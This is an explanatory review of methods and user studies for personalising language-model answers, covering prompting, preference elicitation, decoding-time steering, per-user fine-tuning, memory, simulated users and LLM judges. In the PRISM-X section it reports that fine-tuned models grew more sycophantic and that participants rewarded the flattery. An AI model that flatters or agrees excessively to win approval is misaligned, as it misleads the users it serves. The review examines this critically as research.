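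Pădurean and colleagues tested the method on 960 people recruited online. The table shows how often participants who followed their own tastes, rather than playing a role, preferred the selected answer to the model's default one.

| How the program selected the answer | Food, 5 comparisons | Food, 10 comparisons | Images, 10 comparisons | Images, 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the user's choices | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
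| From choices between random pairs | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain came from asking for any comparisons, even random ones. Ten random comparisons raised the figure for food from 44 to 77 percent, and choosing the pairs carefully added another nine points. Each figure comes from 120 sessions, so the nine points are suggestive, and the three-point difference for images could easily be chance. Participants had probably picked the winning answer several times before the final comparison, and a wish to be consistent may have raised all the rates. The study didn't test a model that read a written description of the participant, so we can't tell how much better asking for comparisons is than using a good profile.

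A UserAlign session took about seven and a half minutes. Nadia might spend that long on a birthday cake, but if she needed a spreadsheet formula, reading the six paragraphs would be quicker. UserAlign also starts over with every question, and it can't produce anything better than the best of its 20 answers.

### Five questions and other people's answers

Asking about preferences directly could take less time if the assistant asks about the right ones. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks where a user typically cares about two to four of 15 possible criteria, such as a conversational tone or formal definitions. If Nadia cared about three of the 15, five questions about randomly chosen criteria would find only one of them on average.

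Their method, CAPE, therefore learns in advance which preferences tend to go together, using complete profiles from other users. When a new user answers a question, CAPE updates its estimate of every other preference too. One version then picks the question about criterion c with the largest expected gain in information:

gain(c) = U(z | h) − E[U(z | h, v_c)]

Here z is the type of user, h is the answers so far, v_c is the possible answer about c, and U measures uncertainty. In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE asks both whether they want a conversational tone. It then asks the user who does about humour and the user who doesn't about formal definitions.

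After five questions, CAPE predicts the full profile and gives it to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer. CAPE is therefore a way to get a better profile, which the model still has to follow. On the scale below, an answer written with no user information scores 0 and one written with the user's true profile scores 100.

| Source of the profile | Questions asked | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
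|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to ask informative questions | 5 | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| The same model, trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Average of other users' preferences | 0 | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

CAPE scores 81 on average, compared with 25 for the prompted questioner. Assuming that every user has average preferences scores 76 without asking anything, so most of CAPE's lead comes from other users' profiles, which the prompted model didn't have. The five questions add only about five points. Choosing the questions adaptively adds even less, since adaptive questions closed 24 percent of the gap between the average profile and the true one, and random questions closed 21 percent.

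The prompted questioner was also a small model. A stronger one might ask better questions, but Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation of frontier models in which 29 percent of attempts to find out a user's preferences led to answers that fitted those preferences worse than generic answers did.

All the users were simulated, and they answered consistently. Also, CAPE can ask only about the criteria on its list. Its questions might reveal that Nadia wants reasons with her recipes, but not that she likes writers who sound as if they have burnt bread, unless that preference was on the list.

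### Adjusting the words as the model writes

Even a correct profile may not change the answer enough. For instance, models told to be terse often still wrote too much. Decoding methods change the probabilities from which the model picks each token, so they don't depend on it following instructions.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, represent a user's taste as a weighted sum of readable attributes, such as "concise", "emotional" or "technical":

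R(y | x) = Σ p_i r_i(y | x)

The weight p_i is how much the user likes attribute i, and r_i is how strongly answer y to question x shows it. To measure r_i without training anything, Drift gives a small model two system prompts. One is plain (s_0), such as "You are an AI assistant", and the other names the attribute (s_i), such as "You are an emotional AI assistant". The attribute's score is the difference in the log probability of the answer:

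r_i(y | x) = log π_small(y | x, s_i) − log π_small(y | x, s_0)

Drift calculates the user's weights from 50 to 100 of their past choices between answers. For each attribute, it adds up how much higher the chosen answers scored than the rejected ones, then scales the totals so that their squares sum to 1. It starts with about 40 attributes and keeps the seven with the largest weights, positive or negative.

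While the large model writes, Drift adjusts its logits, the raw scores that determine the probability of each next token:

h = h_large + (1/β) Σ p_i (h_i − h_0)

Here h_i and h_0 are the small model's logits with and without the attribute in its prompt, and a smaller β makes the adjustment stronger. Suppose that Nadia's weight for "concise" is 0.6 and β is 0.5. At the end of a sentence, the large model has a 10 percent chance of stopping, and adding "concise" to the small model's prompt raises its logit for stopping by 1.5. Drift adds (0.6 / 0.5) × 1.5 = 1.8 to the large model's logit. This multiplies the odds of stopping by about 6, so the chance rises to about 40 percent if nothing else changes. Drift can therefore set the strength of Nadia's preference numerically, while the effect of calling it "strong" in a profile depends on how the model interprets the word.

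With 100 choices per invented user, a GPT-based judge preferred Drift's answers to the unadjusted model's 63 percent of the time, for both an eight-billion-parameter Llama and a nine-billion-parameter Gemma. The weights are also easy to interpret. For example, for a real person who used chatbots only to learn languages, "concise" had a high weight and "old-fashioned" a low one.

The evidence from real people is limited, however. In PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by 1,500 participants, Kim and colleagues found only six people with more than 50 recorded choices each. They used data from these six mainly to check whether Drift could predict which answers a person would choose. They didn't compare Drift with a written profile or have participants rate the new answers.

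In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with decoding methods related to Drift, but not with Drift itself. These methods train a reward model, which scores how well an answer suits a particular user, and use its scores to adjust the token probabilities. One task was to write titles for scientific papers as their authors would. For models with at least three billion parameters, putting retrieved examples of an author's preferences in the prompt beat every reward-guided method. At seven billion parameters, this prompting scored about three points higher than the best reward-guided method on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference text.

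Rezk and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy at predicting choices is a poor guide to the quality of the text it helps write. Some reward models differed by 20 points in how accurately they ranked existing titles, yet the titles written with their help were almost equally good. Drift's success at predicting choices from a few dozen examples may therefore be weak evidence that its answers are good. Steering looked better on a simpler contrast between two summary styles. With the best method, the adjusted probabilities favoured the user's preferred summary 81 percent of the time, compared with 62 to 65 percent without steering.

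Drift uses one set of weights for everything a user asks, so it would handle Nadia's two preferences about length as badly as an averaged profile does, unless the system fitted separate weights for each topic. For every token, the small model has to run once for each attribute and once with the plain prompt. The small and large models must divide text into the same tokens, and the method needs access to the large model's logits, so users can't apply it through an ordinary chat window. Drift also makes token choice more random, which increases the risk of choosing an unreliable token.

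### Training on one person's choices

Training on pooled choices teaches a model the majority's taste. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, keep track of who made each choice. Their method, personalised RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of answers in which a known user has chosen one over the other.
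2. Give each user a user embedding, a learned set of numbers that represents their taste. In one version, it is a weighted mix of vectors shared by all users, e = V·w, where V holds the shared vectors and w the user's own weights.
3. Place e before the prompt, where the model processes it like a few extra words that nobody can read. Any written profile can go there as well.
4. Train V, every user's w and the language model together, so that each user's chosen answers become more likely than their rejected ones.

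The mix saves space and lets users with similar tastes share evidence. If an embedding had ten tokens of 4,096 numbers each, a separate one for Nadia would need 40,960 numbers. With ten shared vectors, the system stores only the ten weights in w for Nadia.

The training objective, P-DPO, adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs without a separate reward model. Let y₁ be the chosen answer, y₂ the rejected one and π_ref the model before training. For user u, the margin by which training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer is

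Δ_u = log [π(y₁ | x, u) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − log [π(y₂ | x, u) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]

Training minimises

−E[α log σ(β Δ_u) + (1 − α) log σ(β Δ_generic)]

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The first term uses the person's own embedding. The second uses the same choices but replaces every user's embedding with a single generic one, so that it learns what people tend to have in common. With α = 0, this would be ordinary pooled training. With α = 1, the generic embedding would get no training of its own. Li and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their first two experiments.

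An unknown user gets the generic embedding, so the answers are close to those of a model trained on pooled choices, although a written profile can still personalise them. The user gets a personal embedding only after they have made some choices and the system has trained on those choices.

Li and colleagues ran a test with ten people, relabelling the data so that seven always chose the longer of two summaries and three always chose the shorter. The model learned both preferences without any description of them. For the three who chose shorter summaries, it wrote nothing. This is correct under the artificial rule, but it shows a weakness of learning from choices. A real person who always picks the shorter summary still wants a summary, but the comparisons contained no evidence of this because none included an empty one.

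The original comparison with prompting used six invented users and Tulu 7B, a small model from 2023. The trained model saw no description of the users' preferences, while an untrained copy had each user's true preference in its prompt. GPT-4 favoured the trained model 70 percent of the time on average, and between 48 and 90 percent for individual users. Newer models, however, follow written instructions better than Tulu 7B. GPT-4 had also supplied the choices used in training, so its judgments measured how well the model had learned GPT-4's own idea of each user.

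In a test on PRISM, the version with 100 shared vectors beat or tied ordinary DPO 66 percent of the time, although both models had the user's written information. Because ties count for both sides, equally good models could each score above 50 percent. The test also covered only 76 answers, for 20 users. Ten of those users were new to the model and had only the generic embedding, so any gain for them didn't come from learning their individual tastes.

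*PRISM-X* (2026), which later tested P-DPO and prompting on real users, suggests that pooled training may already capture some individual tastes because people with different preferences often ask different questions. If most people who ask why dough has to rest like long explanations, a model trained on everyone's choices can learn to give Nadia one without knowing who she is.

### Should the trained model read text or numbers?

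A trained model can receive user information as text instead of an embedding. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) compared embeddings with written personas of 50 famous people. GPT-4 decided which answers each person would prefer, and human annotators agreed with it 78 percent of the time. Half the questions reflected a person's own interests, and half covered subjects on which these people disagree, such as politics and diet.

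Training separately for each person worked well for that person, but it didn't carry over to anyone else on the contested questions. A user embedding did well on the personal questions but poorly on the contested ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that such embeddings represent contrasts badly, giving similar numbers to liking something and not liking it. Among the methods that could also work for people who aren't famous, the best was to train one shared model on everybody's choices, with a persona inferred by GPT-4 placed before each question. It also worked for people who weren't in the training data.

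In a test of written answers, this model won 63 percent of its comparisons on average. The untrained model won 48 percent without a persona and 42 percent with one, so the persona helped only after the model had learned to use it. The test used only 100 questions and a GPT-4 judge, and the untrained model was the small Zephyr 7B. Still, the results suggest that some apparent limits of text profiles come from the model reading them. The quality of the text also mattered. GPT-4's personas (about 209 words) led to better results than Zephyr's (about 264), which in turn beat raw examples of the person's preferences (about 536).

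Training can also improve the text describing the user without changing the model that answers. In *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes several summaries of a user, and reinforcement learning rewards those that best help a second model distinguish the answers the user chose from those they rejected. The approach resembles the trained note-writers that did well at inferring unstated preferences. The summaries became shorter although nothing rewarded brevity, and they cut the amount of user information in the prompt by up to a factor of ten. They also generally worked with other models, including commercial ones whose weights the researchers couldn't change, whereas an embedding normally works only with the model it was trained for.

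An alternative that takes less compute is to revise the profile whenever it makes a wrong prediction. *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (Wu, 2026) describes a method in which a language model predicts a user's behaviour from a written persona, compares the prediction with what the user did, and rewrites the parts of the persona responsible for the error, without any change to the model's weights. With these personas, the model correctly predicted decisions about real disputes on Reddit for 61 of 100 authors, compared with 58 without personalisation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

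### What training costs

Ziems and colleagues note that training on individuals needs a lot of data from each user, can overfit to that user's past behaviour, and takes more computing than prompting or retrieval. Real users provide few choices. The 1,232 PRISM users in Rezk and colleagues' training data averaged 22 each. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, even 100 choices per user weren't enough for standard training. The judge preferred DPO's answers to the untrained model's only 51 or 52 percent of the time. For PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the figure was 45 or 46 percent.

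Sharing evidence between users reduces the shortage of data about each person but doesn't remove it. Rezk and colleagues found that, on PRISM, a reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices correctly predicted 77.9 percent of new choices, while the best personalised reward model scored 74.3 percent. The personalised models may have fitted noise because they had so few choices from each person.

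Training can also affect abilities unrelated to the user. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the shared model got worse at reasoning whichever persona it was given, although it improved on safety and factual accuracy. Removing the persona brought it close to its original scores, so a system could omit the persona when a question has an objective answer.

Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle to training for each user. The system in *ProTTT* (2026) takes 2.82 seconds per user to train on that person's history and store the result as a reusable memory. The method worked only when a written profile guided the training. Putting the profile in the prompt without training made results worse on several tasks. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) applies similar brief training to a model that predicts a user's choices. After this training, adding the user's history to the model's input hardly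 changed its accuracy, which suggests that the training had already captured what the model could use from the history.

Neither method produces a result that Nadia can read. She can't tell what is missing from a list of weights, or correct it the way she could correct a line in a written profile. When she gives up wheat in spring, a system that relied only on a learned embedding would need new choices from her and another round of training.

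## Do people prefer answers personalised by a prompt?

So far, people have not consistently preferred answers personalised by a prompt. In the largest blind comparison, people chose answers from a model with a user profile less often than answers from a model without one. When people judged answers that drew on their own memories, they preferred personalised and generic answers about equally, but they favoured the generic ones when the model was prompted to personalise as much as possible.

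Studies that ask people to judge answers personalised to them are rare because only the person described in the profile can judge, so researchers have to recruit that person, collect their history and ask them. Most benchmarks use a simulated user or an LLM judge instead, but both are poor ways to find out what one person would prefer.

### Four models and 530 returning users

In 2023, the 1,500 participants in PRISM described in a few sentences how they wanted an AI model to behave, and rated answers from 21 models. In September 2025, 530 of them returned for *PRISM-X*, published in May 2026. They were born in 52 countries and lived in 32. Each of them talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which:

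- Generic: Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it.
- Pooled fine-tuning: the same model after training on everyone's PRISM choices.
- Individual fine-tuning: the same model after training with P-DPO, which gives each person a user embedding.
- Prompting: a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a user profile in its system prompt. For some participants the profile contained only demographics. For the others it also had a summary that GPT-4o had written from their 2023 statement, conversations and ratings.

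Participants went through the procedure four times, once each on a subject of their choice, something important to them, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. They typed an opening message, saw four answers and picked a favourite. Then they talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and gave the most they would hypothetically pay per week for each, up to $10.

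| Model | First choices | Odds ratio against generic | Rating against generic (0–100 scale) | Weekly price against generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fine-tuning | 31.8% | 1.46 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | 1.31 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompting | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The odds ratio of 0.80 means that participants chose the prompted answer about 80 times for every 100 times they chose the generic one. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.70 to 0.92, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The models ranked in the same order after the longer conversations. In pairwise comparisons, the prompted model ranked above the generic one 43 percent of the time, and the individually fine-tuned model ranked above the prompted one 65 percent of the time.

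Participants also picked the answer that felt most personalised to them. The prompted model again came last, even though it had a profile of the user. The pooled model beat the generic one despite having no information about the user. In 79.4 percent of cases, the answer that felt most personalised was also the participant's favourite, so people may call an answer personalised mainly because they like it.

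### Why did the prompted model lose?

Length explains much of the result. First answers averaged 262 characters from the prompted model, 306 from the generic model and 355 from the fine-tuned ones. Every extra 100 characters went with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose an answer. For an answer 44 characters shorter than the generic one, that predicts an odds ratio of

1.57^(−0.44) ≈ 0.82

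which is very close to the observed 0.80. When the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant. The adjustment may go too far, because some of the longer answers presumably contained more useful advice.

All these answers were short by the standards of a modern assistant, as even 355 characters is only about 60 words. We can't infer from a preference for 60 words over 45 whether Nadia would want an assistant to cut a six-paragraph answer about a formula to two lines.

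According to the paper, its prompts were not optimised and prompting probably works better with frontier models. Its results give no sign that size helps, since the odds that participants chose the prompted answer first were about 30 percent lower with the 70-billion-parameter model than with the smaller one. But both models are far weaker than those behind current assistants, so this comparison can't show what a stronger model would do with the same profile.

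The content of the profile may have affected how people rated the prompted model. Participants whose profile included GPT-4o's summary gave it an average rating of 59, about the same as the generic model, while those whose profile had only demographics gave it 52. But the two kinds of profile did about equally well in the choices and rankings. The choices are probably better evidence than the ratings, because different people received each kind of profile and one group may have rated everything more generously.

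Outdated profiles are a less likely cause. When shown their own statements from 2023, 92 percent of participants agreed that these still represented their preferences.

### What did fine-tuning add?

Training on individuals added little to training on pooled choices. After the conversations, participants ranked the individually fine-tuned model above the pooled one 51 percent of the time. It scored 1.5 points higher on the 100-point scale, a statistically significant difference, but its lead in first choices was not quite significant. After the adjustment for length, it kept an advantage over the generic model, while the pooled model lost more of its lead, so the embeddings seem to have captured something about people's tastes besides length.

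Fine-tuning also changed the models' manner. A language model scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits, and the researchers estimated how many rating points went with each extra point on a trait, holding length and the other traits constant. Multiplying the change in each trait by its estimated effect gives a rough idea of how much it contributed:

- Specific rather than generic content: 0.46 × 4.88 ≈ 2.2 points
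- Sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement: 0.50 × 2.25 ≈ 1.1 points
- Relationship-seeking, such as acting like a friend: 0.63 × 1.11 ≈ 0.7 points

The fine-tuned models scored about 7 points higher on average than the other two. If these correlations are causal, flattery accounts for a modest part of that lead and better content for about twice as much. The flattery is still a concern, because participants rewarded it after a few minutes of conversation and the study couldn't show how it would affect them over months.

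*PRISM-X* also suggests that inferring preferences from behaviour is unreliable. Participants said they preferred the model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, only about 30 to 39 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Nadia's three follow-up questions about dough could mean that she is enjoying the answer or that she found it unclear.

In a survey afterwards, participants gave an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100 to personalisation based on what users deliberately provide, such as stated preferences and ratings. Methods that draw on chat history, demographics, psychological traits or physiological responses averaged 52.5. Participants' objections to these methods were more about losing comfort and control than about whether the methods were useful.

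### Answers that use a person's own memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) tested much stronger models. Its 87 participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts that produced a list of their recent questions and a profile they could edit. They then added events from the past month. For each question, a program retrieved nine items from this material, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered once with the items and once without.

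Participants saw the two answers side by side and judged which they would rather receive. The screen did not show which answer used memory, but the instructions mentioned this difference, so participants could often have guessed. Removing careless responses left 821 judgments.

| Condition | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious instruction | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
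| Ordinary instruction | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Eager instruction | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

If each instruction received about a third of the judgments, the small differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The gap of almost 15 points under the eager instruction is harder to explain by chance.

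Results varied more between models than between instructions. With the ordinary instruction, Gemini's personalised answers lost almost two to one, while GPT-5.2's and Claude's won more often than they lost, a difference that an average over all three models would hide. The leads for GPT-5.2 and Claude rest on fairly few judgments, but the contrast with Gemini suggests that the result depends a good deal on how a model uses information about the user.

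These figures describe cases in which memory made a visible difference. The researchers had a language model choose 15 of up to 100 questions per person, picking those whose two answers differed most because of the memories. In everyday use, memory would often change very little, and people would presumably rate many more pairs of answers about the same.

One example from the study suggests when memory helps. A person asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over a few evenings. Without memory, the model had to explain how the answer depends on what "they" are. With memory, it found a note about a trilogy of Spider-Man films and recommended watching one a night. The person slightly preferred the answer that used memory.

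Another person asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. The model with memory scheduled the main session for noon, when the person is usually most productive. The person much preferred the generic plan, which suggested late morning or early afternoon and added time for a rehearsal and a final check. Neither person explained their preference, but the first question made little sense without the memory, whereas in the second case the memory only refined an already usable answer.

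People's judgments were somewhat unstable. When ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer in 51 (68 percent). Agreement was 74 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

A simple model shows what this implies. Suppose that each person has a lasting preference, and that each judgment independently matches it with probability p. Two judgments then agree when both match or both miss:

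p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

This gives p = 0.8, so even a perfect judge of Nadia's lasting preferences would disagree with about one in five of her recorded choices. The estimate is rough because it comes from ten people and ignores ties, but it gives a standard for judging the automatic evaluators.

### Five days of relationship advice

A single comparison can't show whether people come to value personalisation as they get used to it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026) reported a randomised trial at Google DeepMind that followed 992 people for five days. Each day, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes talking to a model about their relationships, for example about setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation.

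The first group used a model that had no information about them. The second group's model received a growing summary of their earlier conversations. The third group's model had a profile based on a long survey that participants had filled in beforehand, covering their personality, values, habits and recent life events. The two personalised models also had instructions to use only relevant details and to avoid announcing the information they had.

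Participants noticed the personalisation. Both personalised groups scored their model higher than the control group did for seeming to know them, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations. But their scores for usefulness, competence, appropriateness and closeness were not significantly higher than the control group's. Average closeness was 4.22 with the survey profile, 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without personalisation. All three groups gave higher scores for usefulness, competence and closeness as the days passed.

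The null results do not rule out modest effects. For closeness, the difference between the survey group and the control group was 0.06 points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.3. Participants also never compared two answers to the same question, and people are less sensitive to differences between models when they see only one.

The clearest difference was that, after the first conversation, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the model's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the survey profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a model seems to know them before they have built any rapport. That could explain the drop in the survey group, but the memory group's model had no memories on the first day. As the researchers note, it did have the same instructions about personalising as the survey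 group's model, so the wording of the system prompt may have caused the drop.

Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, and it rose fastest in the survey-profile group. According to the fitted trends, about half of that group's initial gap had closed by the fifth day.

It may also be hard to show a benefit from personalising relationship advice. People usually explain their situation when they ask for it, so the model already has the most relevant facts. Nadia's request for a bread recipe contains much less information about what she wants.

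### Judging on someone else's behalf

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (June 2026), Zhang, Liu and August took real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and paid three people to judge each stage of personalisation. The judges didn't know the users, so the study can show whether a personalised answer looks sensible, but not whether the user would have liked it.

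The first stage extracted facts about the user. The share of extracted facts that judges found problems with was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. Over half the problems were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. In another case, the system took five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter and attributed it to the user.

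The second stage was deciding which facts should affect the answer to a new request. Each human judge marked about 20 percent of the facts as relevant, while five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked 40 to 60 percent. The models agreed with one another more than the people did (average kappa 0.60 against 0.43), but agreement between models and people was only 0.30. Taking a vote among several models would therefore mostly reproduce their shared mistake.

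In the last stage, the models received only facts that most of the judges had marked as relevant, so they could not spoil an answer by choosing irrelevant ones. The judges still rated 54.6 percent of the personalised answers equal to or worse than the generic ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference, the average rating was 3.18. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above 3, while personalisation made answers from Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B slightly worse.

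The design probably favoured personalisation, because the judges saw each fact and gave their preference in light of it. A judge who is told that a user is a Java developer will look for signs that the answer takes this into account. An actual developer might not care, or might already have read the same advice many times.

Some of the early errors are easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the judges' decisions and had the extraction model revise the facts that the classifier flagged. In a test with 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58 to more than 90 percent. Training also brought a small model's selection of relevant facts closer to people's. Predicting which finished answer people would prefer remained much harder.

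### Where memory did help

Memory did better in *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), where nineteen participants solved one problem in each of three sessions, with both an ordinary agent and one that kept notes on their preferences. With memory, conversations took fewer turns over time, and ratings for following preferences and for overall satisfaction rose. Participants mentioned that the agent could handle vague requests.

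This study was small, but memory helped more here than in the advice trial, plausibly because people who repeatedly work on similar problems would otherwise have to keep giving the same instructions. If Nadia asks about spreadsheets every day, an assistant that remembers to be brief saves her from typing "so which column?" each time. Participants still reported that the agent missed some preferences and had trouble when the type of problem changed.

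In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants preferred the personalised answer to an ordinary one in 62 percent of comparisons. This result sounds larger, but it is weaker evidence because the answers were personalised for invented users, and participants knew nothing about those users or their preferences. Participants can't have preferred the answers because they suited the intended user, so the personalised system may have written better answers for people in general.

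### Can a simulated user stand in for a person?

*PRISM-X* repeated its experiment with simulated users. GPT-4o played each participant, using that person's demographics, 2023 statement and description of their values. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations with the four models and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

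Averaged over all the trials, the simulated users' strength of preference for each model correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with real people's, although these correlations compare only four numbers. Simulated users that held their own conversations ranked the models in the same order as people did. Those that read the real conversations swapped the two fine-tuned models, which were almost tied.

Matching individuals was another matter.

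| Who did the ranking | Named the participant's favourite | Agreed on the order of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| Simulated user, participant's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 79% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |

The pair figures are calculated as (1 + τ) / 2, where τ is Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree. The third row compares each participant's ranking with the ratings they gave in the same session, so it measures consistency over minutes. Consistency would probably be lower over several days.

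The result in the first row is only slightly better than a simple baseline. A program that always named the individually fine-tuned model would have been right about 31 percent of the time, because that model was the most popular. Using a detailed description of the person and a full set of simulated conversations improved accuracy by about one percentage point over that baseline.

Simulated users can match the average preferences of real users while getting individuals wrong, because they share some general human preferences. Both simulated and real users tended to prefer longer, more specific and more sycophantic answers, and the fine-tuned models wrote such answers. A simulated user could therefore rank the models correctly without reflecting the individual preferences of the person it was simulating.

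Averaging also cancels out random errors. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it ranked the model in the first position best 44.9 percent of the time and the model in the last position best 7.2 percent of the time. People ranked the model in each position best between 23 and 29 percent of the time. Because the researchers shuffled the positions, GPT-4o's bias favoured each model equally often and had little effect on the overall ranking, but it could still decide any single judgment.

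The simulated users' conversations were also unlike people's. Human participants wrote terse, informal messages and raised subjects such as abortion or immigration, while the simulated users wrote polished paragraphs and drifted towards stock debates such as universal basic income. The simulated users also repeated details from their profiles much more often (3.6 against 1.4 on a 10-point scale) and volunteered more about their values. This makes the assistant's job easier, because a simulated Nadia is likely to say that she is a busy payroll manager who values concise answers, whereas a real one shows that she wants brevity by being curt. A benchmark built on such users may be testing explicit preferences when it is meant to test implicit ones.

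The researchers used a fairly simple method and GPT-4o, which was no longer a leading model by 2026. They expect better results from newer simulators, some of which are trained to imitate real users.

### Why do LLM judges overrate personalised answers?

An LLM judge can read the request, the memories and the answers and predict which answer the user would choose, without playing the user. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested judges on the 291 pairs for which participants had called one answer much better. Participants chose the answer written with memory in 45.0 percent of these pairs. GPT-5.2 chose it in 67.2 percent, and Skywork, a model trained to score answers, chose it in 81.1 percent.

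GPT-5.2 chose the answers with memory over those without it by two to one, but users preferred the answers without memory. A developer who relied on GPT-5.2 would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which answers users prefer. GPT-5.2 agreed with the user on about 58 percent of the pairs, while always picking the answer without memory would have matched the user's choice on 55 percent.

The memories seem to cause the bias. When the researchers removed them from Skywork's input and left the two answers unchanged, it chose the answer with memory only 19.6 percent of the time. Details that echo the memories look relevant when the memories are in the input but out of place otherwise. Skywork did not match the users well with or without the memories.

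Zhang and colleagues found a similar bias. All five of their LLM judges rated personalised answers higher on average than people did, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02, compared with 3.18 for people. Several of the open models gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned the user's attributes, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions made almost no difference to the human judges, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated answers containing them lower. Models that mentioned attributes more often in their own answers also tended to rate such mentions more highly as judges, but this pattern is tentative because it is based on only five models.

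Inflated ratings don't necessarily mean that a judge ranks answers badly. Llama 3.3 70B gave the highest ratings of all, yet its ratings had the strongest correlation with the human average, at 0.38. The three people correlated with one another at only about 0.33. By a standard formula for averaged ratings, a fourth person like them would correlate with their average at about

0.33 × √3 / √(1 + 2 × 0.33) ≈ 0.44

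so the best LLM judges weren't far behind one extra stranger. The trouble is that a stranger doesn't know what the user wants either.

Learning from users' own choices worked better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a simple statistical model that combines 12 features of each pair, such as whether the memories are relevant and whether an answer makes unjustified assumptions about the person. It predicted 72.8 percent of the clear preferences of people whose data it had not seen. People were more likely to prefer the personalised answer when it had more headings and when it was longer. These were the two most influential features, and neither is related to memory.

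The paper describes 72.8 percent as approaching the 73.9 percent agreement between people's repeated judgments. But if both of a person's judgments can contain errors, they agree with each other less often than either one matches the person's lasting preference. By the same calculation as before, 73.9 percent agreement implies that a perfect predictor of that preference could match about 85 percent of judgments, which leaves considerable room for improvement.

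LLM judges are more dependable when they have something definite to check. In PrefEval, the judge mainly had to decide whether an answer respected a known preference, and it was rarely wrong. But a judge has no reliable way to check whether Nadia would prefer the answer that mentions her rye starter.
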